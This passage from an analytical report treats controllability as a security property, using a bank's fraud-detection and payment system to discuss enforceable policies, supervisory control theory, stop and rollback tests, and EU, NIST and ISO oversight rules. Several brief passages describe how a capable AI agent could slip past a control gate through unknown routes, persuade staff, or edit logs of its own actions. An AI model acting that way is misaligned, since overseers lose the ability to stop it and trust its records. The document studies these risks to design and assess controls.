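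The taxonomy's focus on attackers doesn't fully explain why it has no entry for loss of control, since MITRE also lists only what attackers do and does include one. A more likely explanation is that industrial engineers start from a process that somebody must keep controlling, whereas research on attacks against machine learning developed around classifiers, which return an answer and then wait for the next input. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so the taxonomy doesn't cover a pause button that was defective from the start. That exclusion limits the taxonomy's scope but doesn't show that controllability belongs inside the triad.

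### What a list of runs leaves out

The formal theory of security gives a more exact way to state the difference. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a system step by step and terminates it before a forbidden step. He treated each run of the system as a sequence of steps. Because the monitor sees only the current run, and only up to the present, a policy has to satisfy three conditions:

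- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that satisfy all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. An example is the rule that no payment above €10,000 leaves without a second approval.

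Confidentiality often fails the first condition. To find out whether the bank's decisions reveal something about a customer's record, one has to compare runs with different records. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general form for such requirements. It defines a trace property as a set of runs, and a hyperproperty as a set of such sets. A hyperproperty therefore applies to the set of all the system's possible runs. It can express secure information flow, as well as service agreements about, for example, the average time a payment takes.

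Both kinds of property describe a system's runs, individually or together. Controllability concerns what an operator could bring about, which the runs alone may not show. For example, two banks could have systems with exactly the same possible runs, in which payments go out and later settle, and staff sometimes press stop in between. At the first bank, the payment network would block a settlement if the bank asked, and at the second it would not. Only the first bank can stop a payment it has released, but no trace property or hyperproperty of those runs can distinguish the two banks.

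The missing information is a label for each kind of event that records whether anybody can prevent it. Schneider assumed that the monitor has enough control over the system to terminate it, and listed this assumption ("target control") separately from the integrity of the monitor. This separation is some evidence from within security theory against the reduction, because even a monitor that nobody has tampered with cannot enforce anything on a system it cannot stop.

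*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes explicit the distinction between controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, and actions it can only observe. One of its example policies forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this policy because it can block logins and needs only to observe failures and the clock. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor that can only terminate the system cannot enforce this one, because as the deadline approaches it could prevent a violation only by stopping time.

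"Every stop command takes effect within ten seconds" has the same form as the second policy. The bank cannot meet it by adding a monitor that watches for late stops, because the monitor would detect the failure only when it was too late. The designers have to build the system to stop in time, and somebody has to measure whether it does. The reductionist, who calls this requirement availability, has the same problem, because Schneider had already noted that no monitor of this kind can enforce availability with a deadline in seconds.

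*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can insert or suppress actions in a run as well as terminate it. A monitor that can insert a cancellation is close to what the bank needs.

### Two conditions from control theory

Control theorists have used the distinction between what a system does and what someone could make it do since at least 1960, when Kalman published his work on linear systems. Suppose n numbers describe a system's state, collected in a vector x, and that the state changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The vector u holds the inputs the operator chooses, the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and the matrix B describes how the inputs push it. Kalman's rank condition is that inputs can carry the system from any state to any other in finite time exactly when

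rank [B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n.

The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly, and the columns of AB are the directions in which those pushes then spread through the system's own dynamics. Later blocks, with higher powers of A, continue the pattern. A motor on a trolley directly changes only its velocity, but velocity changes position, so one input controls both quantities and the rank is 2. The condition depends on B, which cannot be determined from a recording of the trolley moving with its motor off.

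Unlike a trolley, a payment system changes in separate steps. Ramadge and Wonham (1989) developed a theory for such systems in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. One of their examples is a maze where a cat and a mouse must never share a room. A supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. The supervisor therefore has to act earlier, by shutting the mouse in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own.

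The theory uses the following symbols:

- Σ is the set of all kinds of events that can happen in the system.
- Σᵤ is the subset of uncontrollable events, which the supervisor cannot prevent. It can disable any of the others.
- L is the set of all sequences of events that the system could produce without a supervisor.
- K is the set of sequences that the operator is willing to allow.
- K̄ (K with a bar) is K together with every beginning of a sequence in K, including the empty sequence in which nothing has happened yet.
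- K̄Σᵤ is the set of sequences made by taking one from K̄ and adding a single uncontrollable event at the end.

K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

The symbol ∩ means "the sequences in both sets", and ⊆ means "lies entirely within". The formula means that if the sequence so far is acceptable and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the sequence with that event added must be acceptable too. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, for any non-empty K within L, a supervisor can restrict the system to exactly the sequences in K if and only if K is controllable and contains all the beginnings of its sequences.

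### The condition applied to one payment

In a simple example, a single payment involves three events: *release*, when the bank's system sends the payment; *settle*, when the network makes it final; and *stop*, when the staff press the stop button. The supervisor, which is the bank's control software, can disable *release* but not *settle* or *stop*, because settlement happens on somebody else's network and the staff can press the button at any time. The payment must be released before it can settle, and the staff press the button at most once.

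The bank wants the rule "nothing settles after stop". Nine sequences are possible:

| Sequence | Obeys the rule | Left after enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing happens | yes | yes |
| stop | yes | yes |
| release | yes | no |
| release, settle | yes | no |
| release, settle, stop | yes | no |
| release, stop | yes | no |
| stop, release | yes | no |
| release, stop, settle | no | no |
| stop, release, settle | no | no |

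The seven sequences that obey the rule make up K. K is not controllable because it contains "release, stop", and the uncontrollable event *settle* can happen next. The resulting sequence, "release, stop, settle", breaks the rule.

Ramadge and Wonham also showed that every K has a largest controllable part, which one finds by removing sequences until the condition holds. "Release, stop" and "stop, release" have to go because a settlement can follow either one. Then "release" has to go too, along with everything that begins with it, because the supervisor cannot keep the staff from pressing stop after a release. The only sequences left are the one where nothing happens and the one where the staff press stop. The bank can therefore guarantee that nothing settles after stop only by never releasing a payment.

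The result depends heavily on which events are labelled as ones the supervisor can disable. If a modeller carelessly gives *stop* this label, the calculation gives a much more permissive solution, in which the software releases the payment and ignores the stop button until the payment has settled. This formally satisfies the rule, since no payment settles after the software has accepted a stop. An assessor who receives a formal proof of controllability should therefore first check who can prevent which event in the model, and whether this is true of the real system.

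The bank can do better if the network agrees to a cancellable hold, a period during which a released payment waits and the bank can cancel it. This adds an event, *cancel*, that the bank can make happen, whereas before it could only switch other events off. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, call an event forcible if the supervisor can make it happen and thereby pre-empt others. One of their examples is landing a plane, which air traffic control can force within, say, fifteen minutes but nobody can prevent forever.

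Their version of the condition can be satisfied in a second way. After each acceptable sequence, either every uncontrollable event that can come next is acceptable, or the supervisor can force an event that keeps the system within K and prevents every event the supervisor cannot force. After "release, stop", the supervisor forces *cancel*, so the settlement never happens. The bank can now enforce the rule while still allowing every sequence that obeys it, and payments go out normally until somebody presses stop.

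Holding payments in the bank's own queue before sending them to the network would not achieve the same thing. Staff would have more time to react and could delete queued payments, but any payment already sent could still settle after stop. The model covers only the order of events and assumes that a forced cancellation always takes effect before settlement. On a real network the payment may settle first, so the bank still needs to measure how long a cancellation takes.

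### The argument from undecidability

Some computer scientists argue that nobody can guarantee control of sufficiently capable AI systems. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. Adding a final instruction that harms people to a harmless program creates a program that does harm exactly when the original part finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given program would harm people would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

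Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a broader case that includes a paradox about obedience. A fully obedient machine cannot comply with an order to disobey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. The paradox shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but it doesn't affect the few orders the bank needs its system to obey, such as "pause" and "cancel".

The halting argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that correctly classifies every program. Particular systems may still be checkable, and engineers can choose to build those. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to run any program it does not clear. This will reject some harmless programs, which a bank could tolerate in its payment software.

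Whether a policy's enforceability can be checked depends on a design choice, the kind of language used to write the policy. Basin and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide whether a policy is enforceable if its author may write it as a context-free language, which allows unlimited nesting, like brackets within brackets. The problem is decidable for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. It is still PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required stays manageable but the time may not.

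Ramadge and Wonham's condition takes less computation to check. The computation grows roughly with the number of states in the model of the system multiplied by the number in the model of the rule. But the number of states grows quickly. If each payment can be waiting, released, settled or cancelled, then 20 payments have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, joint states. Ramadge and Wonham address this by dividing the problem into modules. The bank could prove that its stop rule works for one payment and apply the same small controller to each, as long as the payments don't interact.

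None of this requires anyone to predict what the fraud model will do. A gate between the model and the payment network can treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and block them all after a stop. The undecidability argument has less force against a stop function than against a harm checker, mainly because a stop function has to work whatever the model is doing but doesn't have to determine whether that is harmful.

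The gate controls only what passes through it, though. Schneider warned that a system may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that whoever writes the policy must find them all. The bank, for example, might have a forgotten batch-upload tool that sends payments directly. With a capable agent, it is harder to be confident that every route has been found, because the agent may find some that its designers did not know about. An agent can also do harm through outputs that the gate is supposed to let through, for instance by persuading an employee to make the payment. The reply to the undecidability argument is therefore convincing for the fraud system but less so for a very capable agent with broad access.

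### Conflicts between control and the triad

Improving controllability often makes confidentiality, integrity or availability worse. This suggests that controllability is more than those three properties applied to the control channel, because if it were only that, one might expect improving it to always improve security.

A stop function is an attractive target because an attacker can use it to shut the system down with little effort. Flooding the bank's network to block its payments would take a lot of traffic, but an attacker with stolen credentials could block them with one command through a working pause button. The faster and more completely the button works, the more damage he can do.

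Restricting who can issue commands to a system can also lock out the people who need to control it. In attacks on US water utilities in 2026, which MITRE lists under loss of control, the attackers shut out the operators by changing the passwords on controllers that were reachable from the internet. Those passwords were there to keep strangers from issuing commands.

Suppose the bank has two duty managers. It can reach each of them in time on 95% of occasions, and each has a 1% chance per year of having their credentials stolen. If either manager can pause payments alone, the bank can pause in time on 99.75% of occasions, but an attacker has about a 2% chance per year of gaining the same power. If the bank requires both managers, the attacker's chance falls to 0.01%, but the bank can pause in time on only about 90% of occasions. These figures assume that absences and thefts are independent,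 which a single successful phishing campaign could easily make untrue. A sensible compromise is to let one manager pause payments but require two to resume them, because a wrongful pause is usually easier to repair than a wrongful payment.

Overrides conflict with integrity more directly. An employee who can release a wrongly blocked payroll can also release a fraudulent payment to himself. Rollback has a similar weakness, since an older version of the model may miss a kind of fraud that later versions were trained to catch. Observing the system can weaken confidentiality. Staff who need to see why the model blocked a payment may need to see the customer's records, and those records can also leak from the logs staff use to reconstruct an incident.

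Availability usually suffers most. A pause stops legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones, and a hold delays every customer even if staff never use it. If staff need two minutes to notice a problem and decide what to do, a ten-second hold won't help them much. But at 50 payments a second, a two-minute hold keeps 6,000 payments waiting at any moment.

Stopping is not always safe, either. MITRE's entry on loss of control includes an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage. If the bank pauses all payments the night before payday, thousands of people may be unable to pay their rent. A better safe state for the bank might be to keep sending regular wages and delay only payments to new accounts.

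## What documents, logs and interviews can prove

Suppose the bank has decided that its safe state is a pause that holds payments to new accounts and lets regular wages through. An assessor still has to find out whether staff can bring the system to that state. NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*, a guide to assessing the safeguards in US federal systems, describes three methods, called examine, interview and test. Assessors examine by reviewing, inspecting, observing or analysing something, and interview by holding discussions with individuals or groups. They test by exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

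NIST replaced the guide with a newer edition, *SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, in 2022, but the methods have barely changed. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) repeats them almost word for word for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information.

### How far examination goes

Examination includes observation as well as reading. NIST's examples include watching staff run a backup or respond to an incident. An assessor who watches the night shift pause payments during a real fraud wave is examining, while one who asks the shift to pause payments on a quiet night is testing.

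Interviews have a slightly weaker role than examinations. Under NIST's detailed definitions, an examination can "obtain evidence", whereas an interview can "lead to the location of evidence". If a duty manager tells the assessor that she paused payments in March, he should treat her statement mainly as a reason to check the March logs.

Each method also has a depth and a coverage, each of which can be basic, focused or comprehensive. A basic examination supports only the conclusion that a safeguard exists and has no obvious errors. A comprehensive examination, using detailed design and implementation information, supports confidence that the safeguard works as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis". Two assessors could therefore both report that they examined the bank's stop function, even if one read a two-page procedure and the other traced the pause command through every component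 that handles it.

Assessors don't have to use all three methods, and Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number. Their procedure ends in a finding of either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and a "satisfied" finding can rest entirely on documents. Banks have reason to prefer this because, as NIST warns, a test can take a live system offline. But "other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information, so a bank gains nothing by having no logs.

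NIST's procedure for backups is a useful model because it separates having a rule from following it. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined how often to make backups, and then whether it makes them that often. Applied to the bank's pause function, the same approach gives four statements to check:

- The bank has named the people who may pause payments.
- At least one of them is on duty, with working credentials, at every hour.
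- The bank has set a time limit for a pause and defined the state in which it leaves payments.
- A pause takes effect within that limit and leaves payments in that state.

Documents can settle whether the bank has named people and set a limit. To check that someone is always on duty, the assessor has to compare several records. The assessor needs logs of real pauses, or a test, to establish whether a pause works in time.

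### Records to ask the bank for

An assessor of the payment system would want at least six kinds of record:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who may intervene | The bank has given named people authority | Whether they are on duty and their credentials work |
| Stop procedure | Somebody has chosen a command and a safe state | Whether the command works, and how fast |
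| Version and rollback records | The bank kept earlier models and has restored one | Whether an old model works with today's data feeds |
| Event logs | When staff gave a command and what the system did next | Anything the system does not log |
| Drill reports | Staff carried out the procedure on a given date | Whether they could do it without warning |
| Change approvals | Who approved a change, and what they checked first | Changes that nobody submitted for approval |

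It is much easier to disprove controllability from these records than to prove it. If the register lists five managers who can pause payments and the staff rota shows that all five work days, nobody can pause payments at night. The assessor can establish this from the two documents without touching the system. If the rota shows a manager on every shift, a pause could still fail in many ways.

A random sample of log entries can miss rare but important events. At 50 payments a second, the system makes about 4.3 million decisions a day. If staff intervene ten times a month, a random sample of a thousand entries will almost certainly contain none of those interventions, so the assessor should ask for all ten. NIST's focused coverage allows for this because it adds specific items that are particularly important to the assessment to the representative sample.

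Drill reports are probably the most valuable of the six, but even a clean record can be compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose the bank has held a drill every quarter for three years and all 12 succeeded. If the true chance of failure were p, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 0.22. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with a pause that fails more than one time in five. This calculation also assumes that the drills resembled real incidents and that the bank reported every one. The details of each drill can support a stronger conclusion than the count, so a report that records only "passed" is of little use. A useful report gives the time of the command, the last payment released, what happened to payments already on the network, and the people whom staff tried and failed to reach.

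Interviews are most useful for finding what the records omit. An engineer may remember an old batch-upload tool that sends payments without passing them through the fraud system. A night operator may believe she needs a manager's permission to press pause, even though the register gives her full authority. If so, her written authority won't help when she can't reach a manager at night. NIST's list of possible interviewees ranges from agency heads to system operators, and a basic interview consists only of broad, high-level questions. An assessor who asked senior managers those questions would learn how the bank intends the system to work. To find out what staff would do, it is better to interview the people on each shift separately, ask each of them how they would respond if they saw a wave of fraud now, and compare their answers with the procedure and with one another.

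Confident answers don't show that staff would notice the fraud in time, which is a matter for experiments with human operators.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) creates a legal need for much of this evidence when it classes a system as high-risk. Article 12 covers logs, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The bank's fraud model is probably not in that class, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A model that scored the same customers for loans would have to comply. The articles are still a sensible benchmark for the fraud model, because its mistakes can also leave people without money.

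*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 14 demands more than the ISO/IEC definition of controllability, which doesn't mention the system's condition after an intervention. But the article sets no time limit and does not define a safe state. For the bank's loan model, the safe state might be that no applicant gets an automatic decision. For a payment system, the bank has to choose the safe state, as the payday example showed, and an assessor can hold the bank to that choice only if the bank has written it down. Because the article puts "or" between intervening and interrupting, a provider could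 also argue that an override alone is enough, though that argument would be weak for any system that acts faster than people can override it.

Article 14 mostly addresses what the provider builds into the product. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An assessor therefore needs the provider's design documents to see whether a stop function exists, and the organisation's register and training records to see who can use it.

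Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require a record of each override or stop. A provider could log every score its loan model produces and still leave the assessor unable to tell how often staff overruled one, so a buyer would do well to require override and stop records in the contract.

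Article 15 requires systems to be resilient against errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. An attack that disables the stop button arguably alters the system's use. If so, Article 15 protects the stop function that Article 14 requires. The Act does not state this connection, and assessors could easily miss it if they assign one article to an oversight team and the other to a cybersecurity team.

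None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI embedded in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

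COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, attributes the postponement to harmonised standards, conformity assessment systems and Commission guidelines that are still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so these standards will in practice determine what counts as an adequate stop function. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one standard and cybersecurity in another, which would preserve the Act's division between the stop function and the cybersecurity that protects it.

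National guidance can help until a harmonised standard exists. *Human oversight guideline*, from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, covers Article 14, but following it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Without that standard, two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a pause that takes a minute satisfies the Act.

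### American guidance on switching systems off

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, calls for organisations to have and apply mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for them to assign responsibility for doing this and to make sure the people responsible understand their role. An assessor can find the mechanism in the design documents, look for its use in the logs, and check the register to see who is responsible. The assessor can learn whether those people understand their role only by talking to them.

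The provision covers fewer situations than the bank needs. If somebody steals the credentials for the payment network, the bank may want to pause a fraud model that is performing as intended. The framework also discusses the ability to shut down a system as part of safety, and treats security separately, largely in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

NIST's more detailed work on AI security also uses the triad. The agency is preparing overlays, which are selections from its general catalogue of safeguards, adapted to particular kinds of AI system. (NIST calls the safeguards "controls", a separate sense from an operator's control of a system.) According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlays focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The project's title included "Securing AI Systems" until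 October 2026, when NIST renamed it under an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI, the category that would include the bank's fraud model, lists almost 60 safeguards. They include event logging, change control and fail-safe procedures, but none specifically covers an operator's power to override or stop a system. Fail-safe procedures come closest, but in NIST's catalogue they begin when a specified failure occurs, such as a loss of communication between components. A wrongly blocked payroll might not involve such a failure.

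The omission probably comes from the drafters' method. They start from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and look for safeguards against each one. That taxonomy has no entry for an operator's loss of control, so the method gives them no reason to look for a safeguard against it. The gap may be filled, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and has invited proposals for missing safeguards.

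The catalogue contains an emergency shutoff control, which the overlays assume organisations already have. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*, covers electrical power in places such as data centres and server rooms. Cutting power to the bank's server room would stop a fraud model running there, but it might also stop the logs, the staff screens and the software that could cancel payments already sent. If the model ran on a cloud provider's machines instead, cutting the bank's power would not stop it.

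The shutoff requirement is still a good template. It calls for the ability to shut off power, switches that authorised staff can reach, and protection against unauthorised use. If "power" were replaced with "payments", it would cover most of what the bank needs, and the bank would only have to add a time limit and a safe state.

Such a requirement would be most useful for agents. NIST describes multi-agent systems as pursuing complex goals "with limited human supervision", yet it plans to release the volume on agents last. It aimed to finish the series in 2027.

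### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

The most developed precedent is in financial markets, where programs place and cancel orders without a person approving each one. Regulators had good reason to worry, because in 2012 a faulty program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could not cancel only the orders from a faulty program.

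These rules resolve several points that Article 14 of the AI Act leaves vague. The word "unexecuted" specifies which in-flight actions the command has to reach. "Immediately" is more useful to an assessor than no time limit at all, though it doesn't give an exact figure. The rules also cover the night shift, since compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who does.

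A firm must assess itself every year and issue a validation report. Its risk managers write the report, its internal auditors (if it has any) audit it, and its senior managers approve it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. The self-assessment covers systems bought from third parties as well as those the firm built, so a firm cannot excuse a missing kill function by blaming its supplier.

The annual exercise also includes a stress test of the trading systems and their associated procedures, including the kill function, under heavier order flows or market stress. The firm tests message volume at twice its highest figure from the past six months. If the bank's busiest rate were 50 payments a second, the equivalent would be to show that a pause still works at 100. The requirement is sensible because staff are most likely to need a stop command when something has flooded the system with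 activity.

A template from AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, is an example of the written part. It follows the regulation article by article, with separate headings for kill functionality, business continuity, real-time monitoring and limits to access. The separate heading makes the kill function hard to overlook, but a firm could still write a good description of one that doesn't work.

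A more basic limit of the kill function is that it cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted and leaves completed trades in place. A firm whose program has spent ten minutes buying the wrong shares will still own them after the kill command succeeds, and their price may be falling. The halt is therefore only the first step towards a safe state, and the procedure should also specify who decides what to do with the shares.

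Under a companion regulation, trading venues must have their own kill function, which a firm can ask them to use if a technical fault prevents it from cancelling its orders. Many AI systems lack this kind of outside control. The bank would benefit greatly from a similar arrangement with its payment network, which could refuse the bank's payments even if every control inside the bank had failed.

### Checking the records against events

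The main objection to all this evidence is that it certifies procedures without showing that the bank can control the system. The bank writes the register, the stop procedure and the drill reports itself. It knows which documents the assessor will request, and improving a document takes far less work than rebuilding a payment link. A bank could therefore be rated "satisfied" on every item on the list and still be unable to stop its payments.

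This objection holds for documents that only describe what should happen, but it is weaker for records of what did happen, because an assessor can compare these with other organisations' records.

Suppose the stop procedure requires a pause within one second. The bank's log shows that an operator pressed pause at 02:14:07 and that the fraud system changed its status to "paused" at 02:14:08, so the bank appears to have met this requirement. But the payment network's records show payments from the bank still arriving until 02:14:31, 23 seconds after the logged pause. Clock differences and ordinary transmission time may explain part of this gap. The assessor can estimate how much by comparing the two sets of records for payments made earlier that night. If those payments reached the network two seconds after the bank's log shows them leaving, 21 seconds remain unexplained. At 50 payments a second,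 about 1,050 payments went out after the system reported that it had stopped.

The likely cause is that the pause command does not reach a queue between the fraud system and the network. The log is accurate about the component that wrote it, and nobody has falsified anything. An assessor who relied on the bank's records alone would have concluded that the pause worked.

For this kind of check, the logs need to be outside the control of the system they describe. This is easy to arrange for a scoring model, which only returns numbers. It is harder for an agent with broad permissions on the bank's computers, because the agent may be able to edit or delete records of its own actions. The bank should send those records to storage where the agent cannot change or erase them, and the assessor should check both the logs and the permissions on that storage.

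Past events can't provide evidence about a command nobody has given. If the logs show no pauses for two years, perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps something did and nobody noticed. Customer complaints can help the assessor tell which. If 300 people reported missing wages on one morning in May and the log shows no intervention until the afternoon, staff should have acted sooner, and the assessor can ask those on duty what prevented them.

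A record of a successful pause becomes weaker evidence as the system changes. If staff paused payments successfully in March and engineers replaced the link to the payment network in June, the March log is evidence only about the old link. The assessor can use the change approvals to see when the link was replaced and whether anyone tried the pause command afterwards. If nobody did, even complete files give the bank no direct evidence that it can pause the current system.

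## Tests of stopping, overriding and handing over control

Pausing the bank's current system is the most direct way to show that the bank can pause it. Before the test, the assessor has to decide what state the system should end up in, how to recognise that state, and how long the change may take. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the international technical specification on controllability, gives a framework for these decisions, but the bank has to supply the numbers.

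### The ISO/IEC framework

According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions. The first, state observability, is that it represents its states to a controller (the authorised person or agent in charge) well enough for the controller to control it. The second is that it accepts and executes instructions to move from one state to another. The specification calls these moves state transitions. A fraud system is therefore not controllable if its screen is blank or its control button does not work, even if it meets the other condition.

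A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as "releasing payments" or "paused". ISO/IEC recommends that every state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified staff, and have defined operations for entering it. The bank's engineers might think of a pause as several queues gradually emptying. To follow this advice, they would have to decide when the system counts as paused, for instance when no queue can send another payment that the pause should hold back.

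ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. So if a payment system's status screen goes blank after a pause command, the assessor should record an unsafe state even if the payments did stop. The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communications, limited resources and security problems among the possible causes, and an assessor can inject faults of each kind.

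Controllers act through control points, such as a software function or a physical switch. In a control transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. For example, when the bank's day manager goes home, she releases the pause button and the night manager takes it over. The system may carry on as before, because the transfer changes only who can command it. It can be unclear who is in control after a transfer, because the software may still list the day manager as controller or the night manager may not realise he is now responsible.

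Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC defines as the resources spent, such as time and energy, plus any outside effects. For the bank, these effects include delays to legitimate payments during a pause. The original ISO/IEC proposal stated that a transfer of control "should be easily executable, within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". The published version presents this as an ideal, and neither version gives numerical values for "reasonable" limits.

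The ISO/IEC specification ends with verification and validation. Broadly, verification checks a system against its own specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. If the bank specified a pause within three seconds and the system takes two, it passes verification, but it would still fail validation if the pause also held up everyone's wages. ISO/IEC divides verification tests into functional and non-functional ones, and also provides for retrospective validation.

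The two conditions, the definitions and the advice on states do not set pass marks. The specification also has a clause on levels of controllability, but no general scale could set the bank's deadline, because that depends on when the bank's payments become irrevocable.

### A test programme for the payment system

The bank can run most of its tests on a copy of the system connected to a simulated payment network. Software can give the commands, so hundreds of trials can run overnight. The bank can then run a few tests on the live system, using its own accounts, to check that the copy behaves like the original.

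As with real pauses, the assessor should judge each trial from the network's record as well as the bank's log. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) used the same kind of separate record to test software that carries out a language model's actions.

The bank needs to test at least six functions. A pause holds only payments to new accounts, whereas a stop halts every payment. The limits in the last column are examples of what the bank might choose:

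| Function | Trigger | Injected fault | Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A wave of fraud begins | The status feed freezes | Delay before the screen matches the network's record | At most 5 seconds, or a warning that the data is old |
| Override one decision | The model blocks a genuine payroll | The network's reply gets lost | Share of overrides that take effect exactly once | All, with no change to other payments |
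| Pause | Payments to new accounts surge | Traffic doubles | Time to safe state | At most 3 seconds, with wages still going out |
| Stop | Someone steals the network credentials | The main control link fails | Payments reaching the network after the command | None after 3 seconds, by any route |
| Roll back | An update starts blocking wages | The old model cannot read a new data field | Time until the old version makes the decisions | At most 15 minutes, with its old scores on stored payments |
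| Resume | Two managers end the pause | The system crashes while releasing held payments | Held payments sent twice or never | None |

The stopping test is probably the hardest to pass, because a thief who has the credentials can send payments without using the bank's system. The bank therefore needs a way to revoke the credentials, or an agreement that the network will refuse the bank's payments on request.

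The time taken to pause or stop the system should be measured from when the operator gives the command, because the command may then wait in a queue. The measurement should end when the last payment that the command should have held reaches the network, regardless of what the screen shows. It does not include the time staff need to notice a problem.

Suppose the system is releasing 40 payments a second when somebody presses stop, and the last payment leaves three seconds later. Up to 40 × 3 = 120 payments go out after the command. If payments take ten seconds to settle and nobody can recall them, another 400 had already been released but not settled when the command was given, so the stop comes too late for up to 520 payments. A faster stop can reduce only the 120. The bank can also work backwards from the loss it can accept. If it can tolerate 20 payments after the command, the stop has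 to take effect within half a second.

An average stop time can hide a few very slow stops. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants that people can interrupt, therefore reports the median, the 90th percentile and the share of interruptions after which the assistant fell silent within 0.8 seconds. It leaves out samples without a valid measurement rather than counting them as zero. This is sensible when a recording is faulty, but a pause that never takes effect also has no stop time, and leaving it out would improve the results by dropping the worst failure. The bank should count it as a failed command. The share of commands obeyed should be calculated from every genuine command given, including those that got no response.

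The test software can measure the log's completeness by sending 10,000 payments and 100 commands and counting how many have a matching entry. The assessor should also change or delete some entries to see whether anyone would notice. In Xu's experiment, software that cryptographically sealed its records detected all 89 confirmed alterations, and the same software without the seals detected none.

A handover needs its own test, because each manager's button may work while neither manager has control. The test software can cut the connection just after the day manager releases the button and before the night manager confirms that he has control. If nobody has control for 20 seconds, 800 payments go out that no one could have paused. It would be safer for the day manager to keep control until the night manager confirms. The bank should also test what happens when one manager presses pause just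 as the other presses resume.

### Faults, impostors and overload

Agent researchers have already catalogued many of the faults the bank might inject. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes timeouts, reset connections, rate limits, incomplete or empty responses, changes of data format and out-of-date data. Out-of-date data is particularly relevant to the bank's status screen because it can look just like new data.

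The assessor has to check that each fault occurred. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of language model agents. Two kinds of fault took effect in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because they required the agent to use a particular tool. The analysis excluded every trial in which no fault occurred, which left 1,694 of 1,920. If the bank kept such trials, it would count successes under normal conditions as evidence that the pause works in a crisis.

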